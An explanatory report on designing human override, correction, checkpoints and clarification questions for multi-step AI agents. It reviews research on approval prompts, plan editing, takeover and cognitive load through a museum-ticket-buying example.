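# Human Override and Correction of AI Agents: Interface Design and User Burden

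## What does it mean to override or correct an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a user's goal through several steps, acting on files, accounts or other systems. Products that contain agents usually let people approve the agent's actions, interrupt it, change its instructions and reverse its results. A person overrides an agent by replacing or blocking its decision, and corrects it by changing its plan, instructions or output so that the task can continue properly.

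Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write its own, including commands for other software. According to *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these agents can now hold long conversations, keep a goal over many steps, use outside tools, write and run code, and delegate to other agents. Agents that delegate form a multi-agent system, in which a coordinator divides up the task and sub-agents each do one part.

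Researchers disagree on how independent a system must be to count as an agent. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks without human intervention, and reserves the term "human-agent system" for arrangements in which people stay involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires only "some degree of autonomy" and treats that degree as variable. The wider definition suits this subject better, because under the narrower one a system would stop being an autonomous agent as soon as somebody intervened. In this report, autonomy means how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next.

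### The museum tickets

Suppose a family wants to visit a museum on Saturday and asks an agent to buy the tickets. A coordinator directs three sub-agents. The search agent looks for a free time slot, the calendar agent checks that the family can go, and the payment agent buys the tickets. The search agent misreads the museum's page and reports a slot for the following Saturday as being for this Saturday. The calendar agent sees that the family is free this Saturday and raises no objection. The payment agent then spends $120 on nonrefundable tickets for the wrong day.

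Zou and colleagues divide human feedback into three phases: initial setup, the task itself and the period after it. The family could step in during each phase if the product allows it.

| Point | What the family could do | What the error has cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before: writing the request | Give the full date, ask to see the plan, or allow only refundable tickets | Nothing |
| During: the search result arrives | Compare the reported date with the museum's page and correct it | A wasted search |
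| During: the calendar check ends | Notice that the slot and the calendar entry do not match | A wasted search and a wasted check |
| During: the payment agent is ready to buy | Refuse the purchase | The same, plus the time to start again |
| After: the confirmation arrives | Ask the museum for an exchange, resell the tickets, or change the family's plans | $120, and whatever the repair takes |

Override and correction often occur together, but either can happen without the other. If a parent refuses the payment, that is an override, and the money stays in the account. The misread date remains in the coordinator's working record, however, so the coordinator may propose another purchase for the same wrong day. If the parent instead points out that the slot is a week late, that is a correction, and the coordinator can resume the search with the right date. But a correction does not necessarily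 stop an action already under way. If the parent types it a moment too late, the plan changes but the payment still goes through. An override can also be mistaken. A parent who misremembers the weekend and refuses a good booking has still overridden the agent.

Takeover and fallback are also easy to confuse. In a takeover, a person does some of the steps by hand, such as choosing the slot on the museum's website, and then either returns the task to the agent or keeps it. A fallback is what the system does when the agent cannot or should not continue. If the museum's site rejects the family's card, the fallback might be to try again, cancel, or hand the purchase to a parent. Handing it to a parent leads straight into a takeover, but a person can also take over from an agent that is working well, and a fallback can run while nobody is watching.

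An agent escalates when it pauses to put a question or decision to a person, such as which of two Saturdays the family means. An approval prompt is a narrower request to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Many products issue one for every action of a certain type, even when there is no doubt about the action.

Rollback returns files, data or the agent's own state to an earlier saved point. It could remove the mistaken entry from the family's calendar but not recover the $120, because the sale is in the museum's records, not the family's. The rest requires repair, which means all the work of noticing, diagnosing and fixing an error, whoever does it. For the family, this includes working out that the search agent, not the calendar agent, got the date wrong, which may take longer than writing to the museum.

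### Why the same agent can have more or less autonomy

Much of an agent's autonomy is a product setting rather than a trait that grows as models improve. Two companies could build the museum agent on the same model, with one requiring approval for every payment and the other letting the agent spend up to $200 without asking. The search agent would get the date wrong in both products, but only the first company's customers could catch the mistake while it was still free to fix. The second company's customers wouldn't see it until they got the receipt.

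Wang and colleagues' central claim is that deployment, when someone sets the product up for use, determines how much an agent completes between points of human involvement, so the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations. They infer this from 695 publicly reported incidents, not from an experiment that held the model constant. The inference is reasonable, but it does not measure how much of the difference between two failures comes from the configuration and how much from the model.

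The model does matter. Permission to work unattended for an hour is of little use to an agent that gets stuck after five minutes, and a written spending limit protects the family only if the model keeps to it or other software enforces it. People are also tempted to choose looser settings when the model is better. According to Wang and colleagues, practitioners often have to choose between reviewing every step and letting the agent run to the end and report back.

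### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The idea of a person overseeing a partly independent machine is much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to supervisory control. In this arrangement, a person gives a machine instructions, lets it act alone for a while under restricted conditions, watches it, and steps in from time to time to reprogram it or steer it directly.

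The report is now best known for its ten-level scale of automation. At the first level, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves, which is how an approval prompt works. At the sixth, the computer tells the person what it is going to do, early enough for them to stop it. At the seventh, it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At the tenth, it decides whether to act at all and whether to tell anybody. The museum agent could operate at the fifth, sixth or seventh level with no change to its model.

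However, a single number can't describe a system that automates one part of a job heavily and another part hardly at all. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can have its own level of automation. The museum agent might collect and analyse information with no human involvement but need permission to pay. This is less cautious than it looks, because the family's only checkpoint comes at the end of the chain, where the approval prompt may show only the date that the search agent reported.

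### Mixed-initiative interfaces

By the 1990s the question had moved from vehicles to office software. Some researchers wanted interface agents that would act for users, and others wanted better tools that users would operate directly. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), argued for combining the two, so that either the person or the software could take the next step. His twelve principles include asking the user about important uncertainties, letting people start and stop the automation easily, limiting the consequences of bad guesses, and helping users refine a partly correct result.

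His test system, LookOut, did a job similar to that of the museum agents. It read an email, worked out the date and time of any meeting the message proposed, and filled in a calendar entry for the user to edit and save. It interpreted dates relative to the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. When it could not determine a time, it showed the relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Users could set it to act only when they clicked its icon or to offer help unprompted, an early example of user-adjustable autonomy.

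In its automated modes, LookOut chose between doing nothing, asking and acting. Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b the benefit of acting when they do, and c the loss from acting when they do not, both measured against doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p > c / (b + c).

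How much independence an agent should have depends partly on whether its actions can be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers for the museum case, that a right purchase saves the family $5 worth of effort and a wrong one loses $120. The agent should then buy without asking only if it is at least 96% sure (120/125) that the purchase is right. If the tickets are refundable and returning them takes $2 worth of effort, the threshold falls to about 29% (2/7).

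Horvitz's formula doesn't account for the kind of error in this example. Its p expresses doubt about what the user wants, and there is little doubt that the family wants tickets for Saturday. The error concerns the museum's page. An agent that sets p at 99% because the request was clear would pass the test and still buy the wrong tickets. Such mistakes did little harm in LookOut, because a wrong guess left an entry on the screen that the user could change before saving.

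### What has changed

Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervisory control studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas ordinary people now delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. Training gave operators some idea of what the machine could do and how it tended to fail, although the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her work on the "ironies of automation" that it never fully protected them. The family buying museum tickets has had no such training.

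Agents' tasks are also less bounded. LookOut had to produce one kind of result, whereas a request to "sort out Saturday" could lead to tickets, a restaurant booking and a message to the grandparents, and nobody has listed in advance the actions that might need stopping. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier guidance, including Horvitz's, mainly served bounded tasks such as search and recommendation, and does not fully cover control shared over long periods, memory that lasts between sessions, or recovery from complicated failures. They recommend that people be able to override an agent or adjust its initiative at any point.

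A command in everyday language is also more ambiguous than a dedicated stop button, which has one meaning. "Hold off on the tickets for now" might mean stop searching, search but don't buy, or wait until the evening, and the person who typed it may not find out which meaning the agent acted on until they see the result.

### Measuring the load and the sense of control

Cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands, comes up throughout the research on agent supervision. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Sandra Hart of NASA developed it in the 1980s, and people have since used it to assess work in cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. After a task, participants rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration.

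*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the full scoring procedure. Besides rating the six scales, participants see all 15 possible pairs of them and pick from each pair the one that contributed more to their load. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight, and the final score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and report the plain average, called the "raw" TLX. Skipping them can change the score. In the paper's small survey, the ratings of the seven people who completed the full version averaged about 52 without weights and 65 with them.

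A TLX total is therefore hard to compare across studies that scored it differently. It can also hide the cause of the load, a criticism that Pahr and Di Bartolomeo report from earlier work. Two approval screens might earn the same score, one because the decisions were hard and the other because the interruptions were frustrating, and they would need different fixes. Studies of agents often have no workload score at all, since evaluations frequently leave out the burden on the human collaborator, as Zou and colleagues complain.

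The sense of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is a person's feeling that they direct what happens. The term refers to the person's agency, not the AI agent's. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, separate the feeling of agency, an immediate impression of being the one who acts, from the judgement of agency, a considered view about who caused something. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to report it. They often measure the feeling through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were. Researchers presume that a shorter perceived interval reflects a stronger sense of agency.

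Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise steered an aircraft around traffic at four levels of automation. At the lowest level they chose, entered and engaged a new heading, and at the highest they only watched. After each manoeuvre they estimated the delay between the command and its result, and after each block of nine they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. As automation rose, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew. However, the true delays were at most 2.25 seconds, and Limerick and colleagues warn that intentional binding may not suit activities on much longer timescales, so it may not suit the study of an agent that works for an hour.

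The remaining measures, ratings and questionnaires, differ in what they ask about. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire, tested on samples of 236 and 408 people, that covers general beliefs about being in control of one's mind, body and surroundings. Its results would describe the parent's general beliefs better than their sense of control over the ticket purchase. *The development of a sense of control scale* (2015) notes that studies have measured the experience of control in very different ways, and mentions an earlier ten-item scale designed for people under hypnosis. A study of agents needs questions about the particular task, such as how far the parent felt able to change what the agent bought. The answers would still record only how much control the parent felt. Testing whether the parent had control requires refusing the payment and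 checking that the $120 is still in the account.

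## How can a person steer an agent before and during a task?

Until the payment agent buys the museum tickets, the family can change the outcome with little effort. Products offer four main ways to do so: editing the agent's plan, setting limits in advance, sending a correction while the agent works, and taking over some of the steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that offers all four and can browse the web, run code and handle files. The system's coordinator can assign a step to the user, just as it can to any agent on the team.

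### Editing the plan

When a user types a request, Magentic-UI's coordinator asks a question if the request seems unclear, then shows a plan. Each step has a title, details and the name of the sub-agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly or describe a change in a message to get a revised plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.

Editing the plan on the screen only works if the edit changes what the agent does. In Magentic-UI, the user and the coordinator therefore share a plan written in ordinary sentences. A plan written as a computer program could hold more complicated instructions, but fewer people could read it.

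A plan editor lets people add what they know or prefer. The family could write "use the museum's own website" or "show us the slot before paying". But they could not have found the wrong date by reading the plan, because the search agent misreads the museum's page only later. The plan would correctly include a search for a slot this Saturday.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers in which planning continues during the task. The plan appears in the user's document as a list of steps, each with a switch that assigns it to the agent or the user. The user can run one step at a time and correct its result, such as a list of papers, before the next step uses it. They can also let the agent run until it finishes or reaches a step they have kept for themselves. After a large change to one step, Cocoa replaces the later steps that no longer fit, though some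 participants wanted to keep the old steps for reference.

If the museum agents worked this way, the parent would see the reported slot right after the search, before the mistake had done much harm, but would still have to notice that the date was wrong.

### Setting limits in advance

Limits on an agent's actions can protect the user when nobody is watching. In Magentic-UI, the user can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent needs approval to visit any others. The developers also sorted the agent's actions by whether a person could reverse them. The agent always needs approval to upload a file but never to scroll. In doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, a separate language model determines whether approval is needed. The agent's browser and code run in isolated containers, separate from the logins in the user's own browser.

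An agent that reaches a limit should stop or ask rather than look for a way around it. Limits enforced by separate software are firmer than those left to the model, but they need upkeep. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers an isolated environment called a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure it for each new capability.

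How tightly people limit an agent seems to depend more on the person than on the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 53% restricted what their agents could access. The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in these ratings and differences between activities only 2%, leaving 70% that neither explained.

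A limit also has to address the kind of error the agent makes. A $150 spending cap would not have stopped a $120 purchase for the wrong day, and a rule to use only the museum's website would still have sent the search agent to the page it misread. A rule against nonrefundable tickets would have limited the financial loss.

### Sending a correction mid-run

A user corrects a running agent by watching its progress and typing a message, such as "that slot is for next week". The agent has to work out which of its earlier steps the message affects, keep the others, and change its plan before doing anything it can't undo.

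In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how six language models handle changes to a request mid-task, using 165 web tasks and simulated users. For each task, a language model wrote an incomplete or mistaken opening request and a later message that fixed it by adding a requirement, revising a mistake or withdrawing a detail. The message arrived 60% of the way through the run, based on the length of an earlier uninterrupted run.

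When a message added requirements mid-task, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%). The other five models completed between about 23% and 44%. Without the message, Opus met the full request in only 22 tasks, so most of its successes depended on using the message. Its 45% failure rate doesn't measure how often it ignored the user, because agents also fail web tasks when nobody interrupts them.

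Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the message. When agents failed both with and without the message, they usually wrote more text in the interrupted run, so increased activity after a correction is poor evidence that the agent has understood it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test was also fairly easy, because its messages never invalidated work the agent had already done. In the museum case, the correction makes both the search result and the calendar check useless.

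Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 real people use Magentic-UI. Ten changed something in the plan while the agent was working, also with mixed results. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to change a step that the agent had already completed and run the task again from there.

### Taking over and handing back

Magentic-UI displays the agent's browser. When users step in, they get control of the browser immediately and see a notice to tell the agent about any changes they make. They can take over to enter payment details or to complete a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

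*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chrome extension that lets the user take over during a short delay before the agent acts. It highlights the part of the page the agent intends to use, gives the agent's reason, and waits up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the action runs, much as at the sixth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user can also pause or reject the action, do some steps by hand, and then press a button to let the agent resume.

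Five seconds is enough time to see that the agent is about to press the wrong button, but probably not to compare a date with the museum's page. Because the system treats silence as consent, a parent who leaves the room accepts every action.

In Cocoa, users can plan a takeover by assigning themselves a step before the task starts, and the agent pauses when it reaches that step. People rarely assigned themselves steps in a 90-minute lab session, partly because they were curious about what the agent could do. During a week of work on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, including deep reading and decisions about strategy.

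An unplanned takeover is harder because the person first has to find the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the family's, in which a user can't steer an agent away from tickets for the wrong day until they recognise that the day is wrong.

### A pause and resume, step by step

Suppose the parent does spot the date, just as the payment agent is about to buy. A safe pause and resume would go like this:

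1. The agent halts before it presses "Buy", either because the parent pressed pause or because the purchase needs approval.
2. The software saves the agent's state, meaning the request, the plan, the current step and the record of what the agent has done. Magentic-UI stores the conversation in a database and periodically saves the internal state of its agents.
3. The parent edits the plan, or opens the browser and picks the right slot by hand.
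4. The parent resumes the task. Before acting, the agent looks again at the museum's page, the calendar and anything else that might have changed. It compares them with its saved state and revises the remaining steps. If the new slot is at a different time, it repeats the calendar check.
5. The agent asks for permission to pay, even if the parent approved a payment earlier, because that approval was for a different slot.

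If the agent resumes without taking a fresh look, it acts on what it saw before the pause. If the parent buys the right tickets by hand and then resumes the task so that the agent can update the calendar, the agent's next step is still "buy tickets", and it may spend another $120. If the parent only changed the slot, the agent may notice that the page doesn't match its plan and put the wrong slot back. The page can also change without the parent, for example if another visitor takes the last place during the pause.

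CowPilot's browser extension reduces this risk by logging the user's clicks and typing while the agent is paused. A language model removes the irrelevant entries and translates the rest into the agent's own set of actions, and the agent receives them as part of its history. But the log covers only that browser, so it would miss tickets that the parent bought on their phone. Magentic-UI asks users to report their changes, which could cover the phone purchase if the parent remembers to mention it.

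An agent resuming a task needs to look at the page even if it has a log or a report. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used Magentic-UI to order pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. An agent that resumed from that log would have checked out with part of the order missing. The log is still useful, because the agent can't tell from the page alone whether the parent chose the new slot deliberately.

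When a result changes, Cocoa can rerun the rest of the plan. This is reasonable for a literature search, where repeating steps takes a little time and computing. An agent that buys things needs a way to identify which steps it can safely repeat.

### How well the three systems performed

Only one of the main evaluations used simulated users, but the others had small samples.

| System | Who acted as the user | Task | Result |
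|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Language models | 162 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants | Agent alone: 30.3% correct. With a stronger model as the user: 42.6%. With a user who had extra information: 51.9% |
| Magentic-UI | 12 people | Three web tasks at once, in an hour-long session | Usability score of 74.58 out of 100; 41.7% would like to use it often |
| CowPilot | Three of the paper's authors | 27 web tasks | Agent alone: 48%. Person alone: 89%. Together: 95% |
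| Cocoa | 16 researchers | One research task with Cocoa, one with a chat assistant | Median rating for ease of steering: 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat |

Some of the improvement reported for Magentic-UI may come from the simulated user answering the question rather than steering the agent. The agent asked the better-informed simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, but that user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had failed to give one. The user's extra information was a human-written plan for solving the question, which often contained the answer, and the user sometimes gave the answer away despite instructions not to.

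Mozannar and colleagues regard the gains as a lower bound, because real people can step in at any time, while the simulated users helped only at fixed points. This holds for people who notice when they are needed, but real users, unlike simulated ones, can get bored or look away.

In the CowPilot test, people performed about one step per task when working with the agent, compared with ten when working alone. This probably overstates the work saved, because the step count leaves out the effort of watching the agent. CowPilot's developers also knew their system well, and 27 tasks is a small sample. When a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced GPT-4o, the person did nearly half the steps, and the success rate of person and agent together fell to 81%, below that of a person working alone.

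Participants found Cocoa more steerable than the chat assistant. With Cocoa, they changed 28 of the 86 steps they completed. They spent about 34% of the session passively inspecting output, compared with 54% with the chat assistant, and spent more time changing the results. However, they did not rate the two systems significantly differently on ease of use or general usefulness, so the study doesn't establish that the extra steering produced better research.

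All three systems ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in these tests. Current agents fail less often on their own, so a human partner has less room to improve their results.

### Does working on the plan improve the result?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested steering before and during a task with 248 people recruited online. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could step in while the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone worked through the same six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and its initial plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

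Editing clearly helped with one flawed plan. In a currency task, the agent had combined two transactions into one step and would carry out only one. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% did with editing. But editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% when people left the plan alone and 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Across the six tasks, editing made the plans slightly worse on average and had no significant effect on the success rate.

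Intervening during execution helped most when the agent made its mistake during execution. In a trip-planning task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. About 22% of the people who could intervene during execution got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't.

He and colleagues also measured whether people trusted the right plans, counting trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in all four groups, so editing did not make people better judges of plans. Of those who saw the flawed plans and could not edit them, 3% to 21% distrusted them, depending on the task. Being able to edit also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration on the NASA-TLX.

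Each task in the experiment had a fixed right answer and participants had no preferences of their own to add, so the results do not settle whether plan editing is worthwhile. In the Magentic-UI study, people mostly edited plans to include personal preferences. Editing may therefore be more useful for telling an agent what one wants than for checking its work. As models improve, more of their plans will be correct, and there will be less reason to make users check every one.

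### Supervising by interruption

As people gain experience, they seem to move away from checking each step in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

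Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers similarly said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

People seem to intervene mainly to redirect the agent, and less often to prevent harm. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, but only 34% did so when it was about to run a risky command.

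The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. These users are also unusually active, since the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Both figures are averages across users, so people may not be interrupting the same sessions in which they have switched off approval.

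A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean better supervision. The rate excludes errors that nobody noticed, and a good supervisor may have little reason to interrupt a good agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Supervising by interruption also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked eight people to monitor agents on tasks such as travel planning and document processing. Six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer who looks away can often test the code and fix it before release, but the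 parent has only the time between the search agent's report and the purchase to step in.

Since the February study, Anthropic has made a mode that skips routine permission prompts the default for users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. New users therefore start with about as little step-by-step approval as many experienced users had settled on, but without hundreds of sessions in which to learn when the agent tends to go wrong. The earlier data don't show whether new users will interrupt the agent as readily.

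## When should an agent stop and ask?

When a product skips routine permission prompts, as Claude Code now does by default, its software has to choose which actions to refer to a person. Referring too few takes away people's chance to prevent mistakes, while referring too many takes up their time with questions they may stop reading. The agent has to choose without knowing whether its action is wrong or whether the person would notice if it were.

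### A simple rule

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the chance that the person catches the error if asked, and k the loss from interrupting them. Acting without asking has an expected loss of p × L. If the agent asks, the person still misses the error with probability 1 − c, so the expected loss is p × (1 − c) × L + k. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss when p × L × c > k.

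Suppose there is an 8% chance that the payment agent is about to spend $120 on the wrong tickets, and that answering a question takes $2 worth of the parent's time and attention. A parent who compares the date with the museum's page might catch the error 90% of the time. The question would save 0.08 × $120 × 0.9 = $8.64 on average, so the agent should ask. A parent who glances at the phone and taps "allow" might catch it 15% of the time. The expected saving would be $1.44, which is less than the $2 spent answering. The break-even catch rate is about 21%.

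The expected loss from buying without asking is $9.60 for either parent, regardless of catch rate, so the inattentive parent needs some other protection, such as a rule against nonrefundable tickets. If the tickets are refundable and returning them takes $2 worth of effort, the expected loss is 16 cents, which is too little to justify asking either parent.

The wording of the question affects c. The parent can check the date if the prompt shows it in full beside a picture of the museum's page, but not if the prompt only repeats the search agent's date.

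Horvitz's LookOut did nothing if the user probably didn't want help, acted if they very probably did, and asked when the probability was in between. The two thresholds could change with the situation. For example, an unwanted action did more harm if the user was concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rose. Users could also set both thresholds.

### What the rule leaves out

People sometimes refuse actions that were right. If f is the chance that a person refuses a right action and b is the value lost when they do, the agent should ask only when p × L × c − (1 − p) × f × b > k. Suppose the parent refuses 10% of good purchases and each refusal wastes $5 of effort. This lowers the expected value of each question by 46 cents. Asking an attentive parent is still well worthwhile, but at a catch rate of 25% the expected saving drops from $2.40 to $1.94, just below the cost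 of asking. If the exhibition is about to sell out, b could be much larger than $5.

Interruptions are also more disruptive at some times than at others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks, and people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. Waiting for an answer can cause problems too, since the last places may be taken before the parent replies.

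The rule also treats c as fixed, although people may read the fiftieth question less carefully than the first. It considers only asking and acting, although the agent could often look for the answer itself.

### Looking for the answer first

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that direct their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. The agent can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

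An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works, but an agent with nothing else to do should often search first. In one example, the records hold the answer half the time and the person is available half the time. The person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one extra unit of work, even though the agent follows the best policy in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses somebody's attention.

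When several agents rely on the same person for answers, each question can also delay the others. Adding a third task can reverse which of two questions the person should answer first, so scoring each task separately can't always give the best order. The study's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simpler rules, one of which was to ask about everything.

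The method was also tested with language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost 11% less than a policy that ignored the other agents' needs. When the person was always available, it saved little or nothing. In the model, every answer is correct, so c is always 1.

The easiest first step for the museum agents is probably to reopen the page before asking the parent. An agent may misread it the same way twice, but checking again takes little time.

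### Asking what the user wants

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a close variant of the simple rule to unclear requests. The agent estimates how much an answer would raise the expected value of its best action. It asks only if this gain, called the value of information, exceeds the burden of asking.

Suppose the family writes "Saturday", and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance they mean this Saturday and a 30% chance they mean the one after. Buying for this Saturday has an expected loss of 0.3 × $120 = $36. A clear answer removes that loss, so the question is worth $36. If the chance of the later date were only 1%, the question would be worth $1.20 and the agent should buy the tickets without asking.

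In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model lists what the user might mean, gives each possibility a probability, proposes some multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and predicts the answers. It then estimates how each answer would change the probabilities, and asks the most valuable question if its value justifies asking it. After the user answers, it repeats the process.

The researchers tested this method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. They valued a correct diagnosis at ten times a correct guess in the game, so the same amount of doubt could justify more questions in diagnosis. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, which somebody had to adjust for each task. However, the researchers chose how much to penalize each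 question and didn't measure the burden on people.

Asking more can also produce worse results. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that an agent using a similar calculation satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences on a test called ADAPT, about 6% better than an agent that always asked. A model trained for the task satisfied 44%, and the agent asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. An agent may act on an unclear request without asking if the user can easily correct the result, which corresponds to a small L.

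These methods suit questions that people can answer without looking anything up. The family knows which Saturday they mean, so c is close to 1. But they would have to check whether the search agent read the museum's page correctly, so c could be much lower for that question.

### Where to put checks in a long task

An early mistake can spoil every later step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people deal with agents' errors, most checked whether the final result looked right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while the agent redid the rest.

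The researchers built a model that places checkpoints so as to minimise the expected time this routine takes. It assumes that after one wrong step, all later steps are wrong until somebody fixes the error. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then the sum of three parts:

- The time to confirm the result at step j.
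- The chance that every step up to j is right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task.
- For each step m where the first error could be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, correct the error, redo the steps from m to j, and finish the task from the last correct step.

The task always ends with a check, so the program works backwards from there, finding the best next checkpoint for every possible starting point. It puts more checks where the agent is unreliable and fewer where confirming takes a long time or redoing the work is quick. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed checks at nearly every step when the agent's accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and only at the end when accuracy was 99%.

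Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point in both conditions, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions.

Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error happened early and about 2% when it happened in the middle, but added 4.5% when it happened late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted the task.

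The saving may be smaller in practice. The main comparison covered only runs in which the agent made an error, and in a run without one, extra checks can only add time. The researchers also set the agent's accuracy at 87.5% to 93% per step, so only about a third of tasks would finish without a mistake. With a more reliable agent, checkpoints would catch fewer errors. In the model, people always recognise a wrong result at a checkpoint, but in the earlier eight-person study, participants missed the error in 5 of 40 runs.

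The model accounts only for time, which makes it unsafe for purchases. If the museum agents were 99% reliable at each step, the model could place the only check after the payment. The researchers suggest adding money and risk to the calculation, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

### Estimating the chance of an error

All these calculations need an estimate of p. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares four ways to get one. Developers can use the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, but many commercial models don't provide them. They can run the model several times and measure how much the results differ, which multiplies the cost and delay. They can train a separate predictor on past successes and failures, if they have enough labelled examples. Or they can ask the model how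 sure it is.

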